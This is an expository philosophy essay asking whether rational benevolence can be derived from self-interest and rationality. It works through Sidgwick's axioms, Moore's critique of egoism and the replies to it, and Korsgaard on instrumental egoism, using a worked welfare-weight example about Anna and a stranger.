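# Rational benevolence: can equal concern for others be derived from self-interest and rationality?

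## What a derivation would have to show

Rational benevolence is the principle that reason requires an agent to give equal weight to equal gains in anyone's welfare, including their own. It is a claim about what agents have reason to do, so it goes further than the common view that kindness is admirable. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement in *Methods of Ethics*. He held that each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except where that good is smaller, or where they can be less sure of knowing it or bringing it about. Sidgwick thought the principle self-evident, but he also found that reason seems to support egoism, which can conflict with benevolence. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

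Other philosophers have wanted an argument for equal concern. Most people assume that their own welfare gives them reasons to act, while concern for a stranger seems to need justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* treats this asymmetry as tempting but open to doubt. Anyone who accepts it would naturally try to derive equal concern for everyone from the agent's reasons to look after herself, together with what rationality requires.

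### Anna and the stranger

Suppose Anna can keep 3 units of welfare or give them up so that a stranger gains 10. Nobody will ever know what she chose, and the stranger can never repay her. The 3 units are her net loss from giving, after counting any pleasure she would take in giving and any guilt she would feel about keeping them. Guilt has to be counted because, as Heathwood (2011) points out in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, someone who would feel so guilty about not donating that they would end up worse off gives up nothing overall by donating. The case also assumes that we can compare amounts of welfare between people. That assumption is controversial, but giving equal weight to people's welfare makes no sense without it.

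Egoism supports keeping, while equal weight supports giving, since 10 is more than 3. Sidgwick put almost the same question to an imagined "plain man": would it be morally right to seek his own happiness if that meant sacrificing someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to any third party? Sidgwick expected an unhesitating no. An egoist can agree with the plain man about morality but still ask what reason Anna has to act morally.

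Giving does not show that Anna weighs the stranger's welfare equally with her own. Let *w* be her welfare weight, the number she multiplies another person's welfare by when she chooses, with her own counted at 1. She gives if 10*w* is greater than 3, so any weight above 0.3 is enough. Someone who cares about strangers a third as much as about herself would give. If the stranger gains only 4, the weight must exceed 0.75. In general, an agent who can give up *c* units so that someone else gains *g* will do so when *w* is greater than *c*/*g*.

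| Stranger's gain (Anna's cost is 3) | Weight needed to give | Weight 0 (egoist) | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 (equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 0.3 | keep | give | give |
| 4 | above 0.75 | keep | keep | give |
| 3.1 | above 0.97 | keep | keep | give |
| 2 | above 1.5 | keep | keep | keep |

Equal weight is therefore a precise claim, and most familiar examples of generosity are poor evidence for it. In these examples the giver loses little and the recipient gains a lot, so even an agent who gave others quite a low weight would help. An agent who gives the stranger a weight of 0.95 chooses differently from Anna's impartial counterpart only when the stranger would gain between 3 and about 3.16 units. If the stranger would gain only 2, an agent who weighed both equally would not give, and a person who gives anyway has counted the stranger for more than herself.

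### Egoism and self-interest

Robert Shaver's *Egoism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) distinguishes three kinds of egoism. Psychological egoism is the descriptive claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, their own welfare. Feinberg notes in *Psychological Egoism* (1978) that its defenders don't deny that people want others to be happy, but hold that people want this only as a means to their own happiness. Ethical egoism is the view that an agent morally ought to do an act if and only if, and because, it maximizes the agent's own self-interest. Rational egoism makes the same claim without the word "morally". Shaver thinks ethical egoists do best to retreat to rational egoism, since it avoids quarrels about what counts as a moral theory. Rational egoism is also the view that a derivation of rational benevolence has to overcome.

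If psychological egoism were true, Anna could not give for the stranger's sake, whatever reason required of her. The evidence is against it. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues found that people who feel more empathy help more, and then tested a series of self-interested explanations. Empathetic people should help less when escape is easier if they are trying to relieve their own distress, and less in secret if they fear what others will think. Neither change reduced their helping. The secrecy result, which is the closest to Anna's situation, is evidence that people can care about others when nobody is watching, but it doesn't show whether reason requires them to, or how much they care. Gregory Kavka's weaker thesis, "predominant egoism", fits the same facts: people seldom act unselfishly, and mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain large, or when friends, family or favourite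 causes benefit. In Anna's case, this corresponds to a low but positive weight for strangers.

All of these views need an account of self-interest. A self-interested agent aims at her own welfare, or how well her life goes for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists identify welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists identify it with getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Anna's 3 units could be units of welfare on any of these theories.

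### Deriving benevolence by definition

The derivation is trivial on one version of the desire account, where self-interest consists in satisfying all of one's desires, whatever they are about. Any concern for others that it derives must already be among those desires. If Anna most wants the stranger to have the 10 units, giving is in her self-interest. But if she most wants to keep her 3 units, or to throw them away, then doing that is in her self-interest instead.

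The account also erases the distinction nearly everyone draws between selfish and unselfish acts. Shaver compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes someone else onto it. If satisfying any desire counts as self-interest, the two are equally selfish, because each does what he most wants.

In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Overvold turned this into an objection to desire theories of welfare. He imagined a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college, but whose only real asset is a life insurance policy. The father kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and the sons go on to happy lives. If a person's self-interest is whatever he most wants, all things considered, then this man sacrificed nothing, and no informed and voluntary act could be a sacrifice. The economist Amartya Sen had already called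 the result "definitional egoism".

Overvold repaired the account by counting only desires that involve oneself. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since if I badly want my team to win tonight and it does, the evening has gone well for me in that respect. He prefers to count every desire and change what the theory compares. On his proposal, one life is better for a person than another if and only if it contains a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, regardless of which life the person prefers when looking at them from outside. Heathwood supposes that the father, had he lived, would have got over his guilt and had a long and fairly satisfying life. The father preferred the short life, but the long one would have been better for him, so he did make a sacrifice. Similarly, Anna might want most of all to give and still lead a less satisfying life because she gave.

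Both repairs leave a gap between what Anna most wants and what is good for her, and a derivation has to respect that gap. (The same gap separates an agent's private welfare from the total utility she maximizes once she adds her concern for others.)

An objective account of welfare can contain a similar hidden shortcut. If welfare consists in having the virtues, and benevolence is one of them, then generosity benefits the giver by definition. Shaver finds this hard to believe of someone whose preferences all favour ignoring other people and don't rest on false beliefs. Such a person may have a duty to help, but it doesn't follow that helping makes them better off. Shaver adds that David Brink is more hopeful about the strategy, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle.

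### What rationality requires

Instrumental rationality is taking effective means to one's ends. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives an example: if someone decides to stop smoking, it would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes. Instrumentalism, as Fehige defines it in *Instrumentalism*, is the stronger doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but the ends themselves cannot. Way draws an awkward consequence in the published version of the entry, *Rationality, instrumental* (2012): if instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality, then it is not always rational to be moral.

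An instrumentally rational agent serves her own preferences, but, as Schmidtz argues in *Reasons for Altruism*, these need not be preferences about herself. She becomes *Homo economicus*, the self-interested chooser of economics textbooks, only if we also assume that she cares about nobody else. So instrumental rationality doesn't determine what Anna should choose until we specify her ends. Many philosophers nevertheless believe, as Korsgaard reports in *The Myth of Egoism*, that reason directs each agent to maximize the satisfaction of her own desires and interests.

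A richer conception of rationality also applies to ends, so Anna could be irrational for caring only about herself. A derivation could then use stronger premises, but the egoist would have more to dispute, because a requirement to have impartial ends would just restate the conclusion.

Much of the argument turns on the form that reasons take. An agent-relative reason is one whose statement refers back to the agent, such as "it would help me". An agent-neutral reason holds for everyone alike, such as "it would relieve someone's pain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the difference, following Thomas Nagel, with a phone call to a friend. Two principles could lie behind the reason to make the call:

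- For any person *p* and act *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For any person *p* and act *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The first principle is agent-neutral, and it gives just as much reason to make a call that would please a stranger equally. The second is agent-relative because *p* appears again inside the condition. Replacing "*p*'s friend" with "*p*", and happiness with welfare, produces an egoist's principle.

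Both principles begin with "for any person". Egoism applies to everybody in the same way, so an argument that moral or rational principles must be universal does not refute it. The encyclopedia's entry on altruism illustrates a similar ambiguity in "impartiality" with a lifeguard who can swim north to a group that includes a friend or south to a larger group of strangers. If impartiality means one set of rules for everyone, the lifeguard may save the friend, as long as any lifeguard in that position may do the same. If it means equal weight for everyone's good, as rational benevolence requires, the friendship gives no extra reason to swim north.

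Showing that agent-neutral reasons exist is also not enough. Suppose Anna accepts that every unit of anyone's welfare gives her a reason to promote it, but thinks she has a further, agent-relative reason of the same strength to promote her own. Each of her own units then counts twice and each of the stranger's once, so her welfare weight is 0.5. She gives when the stranger would gain 10 and keeps when the stranger would gain 4. An argument for equal weight must also rule out that extra reason.

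### Acting as if others mattered, caring about them, caring equally

The least ambitious conclusion an argument from self-interest can reach is that Anna should act as if others mattered. Everyone needs other people's cooperation, and people who break promises whenever it benefits them soon find that nobody accepts their promises. This can justify a good deal of decent behaviour. But, as Shaver observes, it gives an egoist no reason to cooperate with those who can neither return the favour nor retaliate. Shaver also doubts a reply the egoist might make, that the benefits of cooperation go only to people who really do give others weight, so it is in her interest to become such a person. A long enough record of good behaviour will usually satisfy others, who often cannot see a person's motives and may not care about them. Really giving others weight is also risky, since she may then have to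 make a sacrifice for which she is never compensated.

A stronger conclusion is that Anna should have final concern for others, caring about their welfare for its own sake. Final concern can coexist with self-interest. A driver who slows down near children may be thinking of both the children and the penalty for reckless driving. Anna's case is harder because she gives up something she will not get back.

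Schmidtz offers a self-interested argument for final concern. He argues that people who care only about themselves have little to live for, and that even their self-regard weakens when nothing else makes survival worthwhile. They therefore have reason to cultivate other concerns, which they do largely by habit, since each choice slightly changes their character. This enriches their lives only if the new concerns become ends in themselves, so it fails if they keep treating friends as a means to a richer life. Once the concern is real, it can move people to act even when the act doesn't benefit them, because it was rational to acquire for its place in their lives as a whole.

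That could be enough to get Anna to give. But Schmidtz is frank about how far the argument goes. People have a limited capacity for genuine concern, and he thinks that trying to care about everyone would impoverish a life. Someone struggling to survive may be unable to afford the extra concerns at all, and some people could find enough to live for in ambitious projects of their own. Concern for others comes out as reasonable for most people, with no requirement that they care equally or that everyone care. (He does think morality requires respect for everyone, by which he means limits on how we treat people as we pursue our goals.)

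The remaining conclusion, equal concern, is the only one that amounts to rational benevolence. It does not follow from final concern, because a parent can love two children for their own sakes and still put one of them first.

### Four tests

Anna's case suggests four questions to put to any proposed derivation.

1. Does it use only self-interest and rationality? A premise that people already want to help, or that no one's good matters more than anyone else's, takes for granted much of what was in dispute.
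2. Does it give equal weight? Anna should give whenever the stranger would gain more than 3 units, and keep whenever the stranger would gain less.
3. Does it cover those who can offer nothing? Sidgwick's principle took in the good of all sentient beings, many of whom will never be in a position to trade, vote or take revenge.
4. Does it hold in the secret one-off case, with no reputation to protect and no later meeting to worry about?

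An argument can pass one of the last two tests and fail the other, though they are easy to confuse. Pulling a helpless child out of a river in front of a crowd may greatly improve the rescuer's reputation, so a self-interested argument can give a reason to save the child when people are watching and still give none when nobody is. In the reverse case, a powerful neighbour can easily repay a kindness, but not one that the neighbour never learns of.

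In ordinary life people can rarely be sure of not being found out, which gives egoists a good practical reason to behave well. An egoist might therefore object that the secret case is artificial. This objection doesn't affect the principle. If Anna should give only because secrets tend to come out, her reason is the risk to herself, and that reason weakens as she gets better at keeping secrets.

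## Sidgwick's argument from equal importance to benevolence

Sidgwick's principle covers Anna's secret gift, since it makes no exception for acts that nobody will find out about or repay. He still had to give an egoist some reason to accept it. He argued for it twice in *The Methods of Ethics*, which came out in 1874 and reached its seventh edition in 1907. In Book III he deduces benevolence from axioms he takes to be self-evident. In Book IV he applies the same reasoning to an egoist and explains how the egoist can avoid its conclusion.

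### The axioms

Before stating his axioms, Sidgwick spends most of Book III examining the rules of ordinary morality, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and finds none of them self-evident. Shaver (2014), in *Sidgwick's Axioms and Consequentialism*, lists the four tests Sidgwick applied. The terms of a proposition must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident on reflection, and it must be consistent with whatever else seems self-evident. Finally, if someone denies it, we must have more reason to suspect them of error than ourselves. Sidgwick also warned against "sham-axioms", which look certain only because they are circular. One example is the rule that we ought to give every man his own, if "his own" just means what it is right for him to have.

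The argument that Sidgwick thought could meet these standards runs as follows.

1. *Justice.* If an act is right for me and wrong for you, there must be some difference between our natures or circumstances, beyond the fact that we are two different people.
2. *Prudence.* A mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one moment of one's life than about another. Allowing for uncertainty, nobody should prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one.
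3. *Equal importance.* From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's, unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other.
4. *General good.* A rational being ought to aim at good generally, as far as she can attain it, and not merely at a part of it.
5. *Benevolence.* Therefore each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about.

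Sidgwick deduces benevolence from two principles alone, equal importance and general good. His principle of justice is too weak to help, because egoism already treats like cases alike. Sidgwick thought the principle's main effect was to put the burden of proof on anyone who treats another person in a way he would complain of if he were treated that way.

Prudence provides the model for the argument. We form the idea of a person's good on the whole by adding up the goods of the different moments of their life, and no moment counts for more merely because it comes sooner. Sidgwick forms the idea of universal good in the same way, by adding up the goods of all sentient beings. If *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on stand for the good of each individual, then universal good is

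*U* = *G*₁ + *G*₂ + *G*₃ + …

with the same coefficient of 1 in front of every term. When Anna gives up 3 units so that the stranger gains 10, *U* rises by 7. Aiming at the largest *U* therefore gives the stranger equal weight, and the sum also includes those who can never return a favour.

The deduction needs both of its premises. The equal importance premise only compares amounts of good. Broad, whom Shaver discusses, thought an egoist could agree that five units of pleasure for someone else are more good than four for himself, and still deny that he has any duty to produce more good. The general good premise does impose a duty, but Shaver observes that it allows an agent to give some person or group special weight while aiming at everyone's good. For example, Anna could satisfy it while counting each of her own units twice.

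The argument depends mostly on general good, and philosophers disagree about how substantive that premise is. Shaver's *Utilitarianism and Egoism in Sidgwickian Ethics*, a reply to David Phillips, reports Phillips's view that the premise is analytic, or true by virtue of what its words mean. It is natural to suspect this, because Sidgwick defines "good" in terms of what one has reason to aim at. Shaver answers the suspicion in his 2014 paper with one of Sidgwick's fuller definitions, on which "ultimate good on the whole" is what a rational being would desire and seek if she had an equal concern for all existence. General good is then the claim that one ought to aim at whatever one would reasonably desire if one cared equally about everyone, which is not a tautology. But this definition includes equal concern, so an egoist can accept it and still ask why she should aim at what she would desire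 if she had a concern that she lacks.

Sidgwick did consider a different objection, that ordinary people think they owe more to their families and friends than to strangers. He replied that each of us can usually do the most good by looking after a few people close to us, so an impartial principle would recommend a good deal of partiality in practice. He also thought that rational benevolence might be self-limiting, because people don't always promote the general good best by aiming at it directly. Both points are about how to apply the principle, and neither gives Anna's 3 units extra weight when she already knows that the stranger would gain 10.

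Sidgwick's axioms also fill what he saw as a gap in J. S. Mill's better-known argument for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone's equally. Mill argued that each person desires their own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together. Sidgwick objected that when each person desires a different part of the general happiness, nobody thereby desires the whole. Anna wants her 3 units and the stranger wants the 10, but it doesn't follow that either of them wants the larger total, let alone that either ought to. Sidgwick thought that only something like his intuition of benevolence could fill the gap, so he replaced Mill's attempt to derive equal concern from self-interest with an appeal to reason.

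### The proof and the egoist's way out

Sidgwick recognised that it is odd to try to prove a first principle to someone who rejects it. If the principle rested on other premises, those premises would be the real first principles. An egoist would also have to start from her own principle and reach a conclusion that overrules it. In the "proof" of Book IV, chapter ii, Sidgwick therefore grants that egoism has some validity, then argues that it needs a more comprehensive principle to complete it.

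1. The egoist holds that she ought to take her own happiness as her ultimate end.
2. She adds that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe as well as good for her. She might do so by claiming that nature designed her to seek it.
3. From that point of view, her happiness cannot be a more important part of good than the equal happiness of anyone else.
4. So universal happiness is what is good without qualification, and a reasonable agent ought to aim at it.

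The egoist's position runs into trouble at step 2. She has tried to justify pursuing her own happiness by appealing to a standpoint that isn't hers, and from that standpoint the stranger's happiness has just as good a claim. Since she relied on that standpoint to justify herself, she can't abandon it when it favours somebody else.

The egoist avoids the argument by stopping at step 1. If she claims only that she ought to seek her own happiness, Sidgwick sees no opening for an argument. He writes that nobody can prove to her that the difference between her happiness and another's "is not for him all-important". In the concluding chapter, he connects this concession with the separateness of persons. Shaver (2020), in *Sidgwick's Distinction Passage*, reads that passage as defending only the assumption that there are separate individuals.

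The utilitarian can then only show the egoist what she stands to gain or lose by following utilitarian rules, or appeal to her sympathies. Sidgwick denies that pointing out rewards and punishments is a proof. It can lead the egoist to promote the general happiness, but only as a means to her own.

The escape costs her surprisingly little. Anna can keep her 3 units, and agree that the stranger, in her place, would also have reason to keep them. What she can no longer do is defend her choice by saying that the world is better for it, or that her happiness is a good thing which somebody ought to protect. An egoist who wanted that kind of justification has lost something. One who merely wanted to know what to do still has her answer. (Sidgwick also had a counter-question for her, about why she should care about her own future feelings, but he decided not to press it.)

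### Axioms that an egoist can accept

If a reasonable egoist can refuse the proof, it is hard to see how benevolence passed Sidgwick's fourth test. Sidgwick thought he had no more reason to suspect the egoist of error than to suspect himself, so the egoist's dissent should have disqualified benevolence.

Shaver's 2014 paper offers a solution. Sidgwick attaches the phrase "from the point of view of the universe" only to equal importance, but Shaver thinks we should read it into general good and benevolence too. He understands it as a point of view from which one has no special concern for oneself. On his reading the argument becomes:

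1. From a point of view without special concern for myself, one thing I ought to do is be indifferent between giving a benefit to one person and giving it to another, unless one choice would produce more good.
2. From that point of view, one thing I ought to do is aim at the good of everyone.
3. So from that point of view, one thing I ought to do is aim at anyone else's good as much as my own, unless one choice would produce more good.

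An egoist can accept every step of the argument and still decline to take up the point of view of the universe. Some of Sidgwick's passages support this reading. In the second and third editions he wrote that we can evade the duty to aim at good generally only by denying that there is any universal good, which is close to how the egoist escapes the proof. Elsewhere he describes preferring the greater good to one's own as reasonable "from the point of view of the universe". Shaver admits that other passages count against this reading, since Sidgwick sometimes writes as though general good and egoism were incompatible. Shaver attributes those passages to carelessness, because otherwise the axioms would fail Sidgwick's own test.

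The other half of the reading concerns the repeated phrase "one thing I ought to do." Shaver takes each axiom to state what W. D. Ross later called a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. He tests this on a case of T. M. Scanlon's. A man trapped in a television transmission unit is getting painful shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching for fifteen minutes. Even if the viewers' pleasure adds up to more good than his relief, it seems clearly wrong to leave him there until the match ends. That would refute benevolence as a complete account of what to do, but not the claim that the viewers' enjoyment is one reason, though an outweighed one, to keep broadcasting. Ross and Broad, who both rejected utilitarianism, accepted a prima facie duty of benevolence.

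To get from there to utilitarianism, Sidgwick must also show that no other principle passes his tests, and Shaver thinks he sometimes cheats. It is unfair to dismiss the duty to keep promises on the grounds that it conflicts with other duties, since benevolence does too. Other objections to the duty are fairer. Suppose I have promised someone food and then discover that it is poisoned, but they don't believe me and won't release me from the promise. It is unclear whether I have any reason to deliver it, so the duty seems to have an internal problem. But benevolence has one too. Sidgwick wanted to maximize the total amount of good, and Shaver finds no argument in the *Methods* for choosing the total over the average.

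For Anna, the condition about the point of view matters more than the number of other duties. If she takes up the point of view of the universe, she sets aside any special concern for herself, so her welfare weight for the stranger is 1, but otherwise the axioms allow her to give the stranger no weight. Deriving rational benevolence therefore needs the further premise that reason requires her to take up that point of view. Shaver says Sidgwick would need such an intuition to choose utilitarianism over egoism, but never claims that it passes his own tests.

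### Moore's attempt to close the escape

G. E. Moore argued in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that the egoist can't avoid Sidgwick's argument by relying on the words "for me" and "for him", because they have no meaning that could help her.

His target is the phrase "my own good". A thing can belong to me, and so can my possession of it, but Moore denied that its goodness can belong to me. If I call something my own good, I can only mean that my having it is good absolutely, or good without reference to anyone in particular. His argument then goes like this:

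1. According to the egoist, each person ought to pursue only their own good.
2. To call something "my good" is to claim that my having it is good absolutely.
3. If my having it is good absolutely, everyone has as much reason to promote my having it as I do.
4. So everyone has reason to promote everyone's good, which the egoist denies.

Moore went further, arguing that if a person's happiness ought to be his sole end, it must be the only good thing there is. Egoism makes this claim about every person's happiness, so it implies that a huge number of different things are each the only good thing. Moore called this "an absolute contradiction" and thought no theory could be more completely refuted.

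Moore then considered four things Sidgwick might have meant by calling an end rational for one person in particular: that the happiness will belong to that person alone, that pursuing it is his best way of adding to universal good, that he merely desires it or thinks it good, or that it is especially fitting that he in particular pursue it. Moore argued that on each reading, either the person's happiness is part of universal good, in which case others have reason to promote it too, or the person has no reason to pursue it. He allowed that people may often do the most good by looking after themselves, but this is "egoism as a doctrine of means", which a utilitarian can accept.

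### Three replies to Moore

*The Decline of Egoism* (Shaver 2022) reports that Moore convinced very few philosophers. Among the replies it collects is one from H. A. Prichard, who opposed egoism himself. Prichard pointed out that an egoist need not talk about "my good". She can say that each person ought to pursue their own happiness, and Moore's analysis of "my good" then does not apply. Sidgwick's official definition of egoism already takes this form. The principle that, for any person *p*, *p* ought to promote *p*'s happiness is agent-relative, like the principle about phoning one's own friends. It is consistent because it gives Anna and the stranger different aims without describing anything as the only good.

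Moore would ask why Anna ought to pursue her happiness if it isn't good. An egoist can answer that the "ought" is basic, as Moore's own duty to maximize the good must be. Moore may find that unsatisfying, but an unexplained first principle is not a contradiction, and he set out to show that egoism contradicts itself.

Broad's reply concedes much more to Moore but still defeats his argument. In Broad (1930), *Five Types of Ethical Theory*, the egoist agrees that equally pleasant states of mind are equally good, whoever has them, but adds that the only good things each person is properly concerned with are their own states of mind. So Anna can admit that the stranger's 10 units are a greater good than her 3, but hold that this greater good isn't her proper concern. Moore's third step fails because something can be good absolutely without giving everybody the same reason to promote it.

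Moore had tried to block this move by claiming that to call a relation "fitting" can only mean that its existence is good in itself, which would put it back into the sum of universal good with everything else. Broad treated fittingness as a separate consideration, which can make an act wrong however good its consequences are. Many people who aren't egoists think this way. Prichard held that a man's relation to his own father can justify doing a smaller good for his father instead of a greater good for a stranger. Many also think that one should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. If these views are coherent, then the egoist's view is too. Broad was defending only the coherence of egoism, and he thought that common sense would reject pure egoism as "grossly immoral".

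The disagreement is about Moore's explicit principle that an act can be justified only by its bringing about the most absolute good possible. Broad called this the purely teleological view. Two variants of Moore's argument avoid the phrase "my good" but rely on the same principle. Hastings Rashdall asked why, if pleasure is the end, reason should attach more importance to one man's pleasure than to another's. Bertrand Russell thought that caring only about one's own good would be as odd as a man's thinking on Sundays only of his welfare on future Sundays. These arguments have force for someone who already believes that the amount of good is all that matters, but the egoist doesn't believe this, so they can't show that she is inconsistent.

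A third reply is that "good for me" is a concept that doesn't reduce to good absolutely plus a fact about who has it. Shaver cites J. L. Mackie and Michael Smith for this view, on which what is good for Anna gives reasons only to Anna. Moore's dilemma was that her happiness is either good in itself or not good at all, but on this view it can be good for her without being good absolutely. This concept is familiar, since anyone who compares Anna's welfare with the stranger's already uses some notion of what is good for each of them. Moore could still insist that welfare gives reasons only when it is also good absolutely, but he would need an argument beyond the meaning of "my good".

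A more modest argument survives all three replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism suggests that something close to Moore's reasoning is plausible for certain bad things, above all pain. When I try to relieve my own headache, my reason seems to be how it feels, not that it is mine. If so, I have a reason to relieve anyone's headache. This argument depends on a judgment about what the reason is, so an egoist can resist it by insisting that "it is mine" is an essential part. Even if she accepts the argument, she has admitted only that other people's pain gives her some reason to act, and she may still have a further reason to relieve her own.

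### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick wrote that even someone who finds benevolence self-evident might hold that it is irrational to sacrifice her own happiness to any other end. He held both views himself. If Anna does too, reason requires her to give the 10 units to the stranger and also to keep the 3 for herself. Skelton (2025), in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, defines the resulting dualism as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality". This is a strong thesis because "coordinate" means that the two have an equal claim on reason. Skelton examines Sidgwick's arguments for utilitarianism, for egoism and for the dualism separately. The dualism needs its own argument because two principles could each have some claim on reason without those claims being equal.

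In *The Methods of Ethics* Sidgwick looked hard for a natural way to remove the conflict between self-interest and duty. He considered the law, public opinion and conscience, and found that in a tolerable society they usually make it in people's interest to behave decently. But there are exceptions, and utilitarianism often requires larger sacrifices than ordinary morality does. If someone breaks an accepted moral rule on utilitarian grounds, she will face public disapproval for doing her duty.

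Sympathy looked more promising. Sidgwick thought that few kinds of imprudence were worse than selfishness, since people who think only of themselves soon tire of their pleasures and miss the satisfaction of wider interests. Enlightened self-interest would therefore lead most people to become more sympathetic than they are, but it wouldn't make their interests coincide with their duty. Someone might have nothing to live for if she lost one or two particular people, but duty may require her to risk her life for strangers. Sympathy can also conflict with duty, because most of us feel far more for our families than for mankind, and duty may require us to sacrifice our families' happiness as well as our own. Sidgwick also noticed that relieving misery means spending time around it, so a sympathetic person might be happier doing something less useful.

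That left religion. If God wants universal happiness and adequately rewards those who promote it, promoting it is always in one's interest. By an "adequate" reward Sidgwick meant one just large enough to make doing her duty worth a person's while, even if it doesn't match what she deserves. He also noted that the guarantee need not come from a personal God, since Buddhists attribute the rewards of right conduct to an impersonal law. He needed some assurance, beyond anything we can observe, that acting virtuously is always in one's interest.

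Sidgwick found the principle of benevolence as clear as any axiom of arithmetic, but he had no similar intuition that he would be rewarded for acting on it. He wished it were true, but noted that many wishes do not come true. He ends the book by asking whether we may believe in the reward because practical reason would otherwise contradict itself. He thought the answer depended on how we justify beliefs in general. If science rests entirely on self-evident premises, ethics should meet the same standard. If science also relies on assumptions that we accept because our beliefs would be incoherent without them, a similar assumption in ethics is harder to rule out.

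Without such an assumption, Sidgwick thought, morality would survive but we could not make it completely rational. Duty and self-interest would still agree in most cases. When they clearly conflicted, practical reason would be "divided against itself", and the stronger non-rational impulse would decide. Orsi separates this practical problem from an epistemic one in *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008), which is that egoism and utilitarianism cannot both be self-evident if they conflict. Sidgwick was unhappy with the result. Skelton's *On Henry Sidgwick's "My Station and Its Duties"* repeats Sidgwick's reported remark to a friend that the first word of his book was "Ethics" and the last was "failure". Sidgwick spent much of his life investigating psychic phenomena, and Mulgan argues in *Sidgwick, Origen, and the Reconciliation of Egoism and Morality* that few philosophers now see how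 closely this work was connected with the dualism.

Brink (1988), in *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason*, distinguishes two interpretations of the conflict between utilitarianism and egoism. On one, they are competing moral theories. On the other, utilitarianism is the correct theory of morality and egoism is the correct theory of what it is rational for an individual to do. Brink thinks the second is Sidgwick's considered view. If he is right, the *Methods* supports benevolence as a moral duty but not as a requirement of reason, and Anna could be rational in keeping her 3 units even though it would be wrong.

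### Would rewards remove the contradiction?

Moore was scornful of Sidgwick's appeal to God, and objected in *Hedonism* that no change in the facts can cure a contradiction. If it is contradictory to hold both that Anna's happiness is the only good and that everyone's happiness is the only good, it remains contradictory even if the same act produces both her happiness and everyone's. Moore also denied that any deep problem remained, because he thought choosing between one's own good and other people's is no different in principle from choosing which of two other people to benefit.

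The objection succeeds only if Sidgwick's two principles are claims about the sole good, but he could instead state them as claims about what one ought to do. Two such claims can conflict in some circumstances and not in others. For example, "you ought to catch the first train" and "you ought to travel with your brother" conflict only if your brother is taking a later train. On Shaver's 2014 reading, too, the axioms do not contradict egoism. A conflict arises only when someone may reasonably either take up the point of view of the universe or refuse to, and the two choices lead to different acts. Rewards could ensure that both choices always lead to the same act.

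Moore's objection still has some force against the idea that rewards would make ethics fully coherent. Rational egoism is a claim about why an agent ought to act, as well as what she ought to do. Suppose that Anna is certain to receive 4 units in an afterlife if she gives her 3 units to the stranger. Egoists and utilitarians now agree that she should give, but for different reasons. The egoist points to Anna's net gain of 1 unit, and the utilitarian points to the benefits for both Anna and the stranger. If each explanation is meant to be the only correct one, no reward can make them both true.

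The reward also doesn't change how much Anna cares about the stranger. It would reproduce the choices of someone who gives equal weight to everyone only if it exceeded 3 units whenever the stranger would gain more than 3, and stayed below 3 whenever the stranger would gain less. An egoist who believed in this scheme would make the same choices as a perfectly benevolent person while giving others' welfare a weight of 0. If she stopped believing in it, she would keep the 3 units.

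## How well supported rational egoism is

Sidgwick's argument for benevolence needs a premise he never established, that reason requires Anna to take up the point of view of the universe. But rational egoism may need an unsupported premise too. If it does, an egoist can't assume that Anna should keep the 3 units unless her opponents prove otherwise. Egoists have mainly relied on the ideas that egoism is just instrumental rationality and that the separateness of persons gives each of us a special reason to look after ourselves. Critics have also argued that evolution might make egoism seem true even if it were false.

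### Egoism and the means-end principle

Korsgaard argues that instrumental egoism is inconsistent. This is the view that reason only requires us to take the means to our ends, and that doing so amounts to maximizing our own satisfaction. Many egoists hold it, and so think of egoism as modest. But the means-end principle sets no ends, while the egoist's principle requires the agent to pursue the greatest overall satisfaction of her desires and to prefer this to any particular thing she wants.

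An instrumental egoist will reply that the greatest satisfaction is just the sum of the ends the agent already has, not a further end. Korsgaard thinks this repeats Mill's mistake about the general happiness. Just as maximizing everyone's happiness may mean sacrificing someone, maximizing a person's total satisfaction usually means leaving some of her desires unsatisfied. If she has to give up something she badly wants for the sake of a larger total, the means-end principle gives her no reason to be prudent.

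The egoist could avoid this conflict by claiming that people never really want anything that would lower their total satisfaction. Korsgaard tests this claim on two cases. Someone who mistakes white vinegar for vodka doesn't really want to drink what is in the glass, and will put it down once we correct him. An instrumental egoist has to say that a heroin addict doesn't really want heroin either, although he plainly does. If we are tempted to agree that he doesn't "really" want it, this is because we think wanting it is irrational, which is a judgment about his ends.

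The claim also makes the egoist's principle a description of behaviour rather than a guide to it. If people wanted only what served their greatest satisfaction, they would follow the principle automatically and violate it only through a factual mistake. Korsgaard points out that even if we could predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticized, we wouldn't conclude that reason requires them to.

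The egoist therefore has to admit that people can be tempted to act imprudently. Suppose a woman is afraid of the dentist's drill and would rather stay at home. If her wish to avoid a later toothache were strong enough to get her to the dentist, she would not be tempted to skip the appointment. If she goes, it must be because she thinks going is better for her overall. Egoism thus assumes that a judgment about what is reasonable can move people to act, an assumption egoists often find suspicious when moralists make it.

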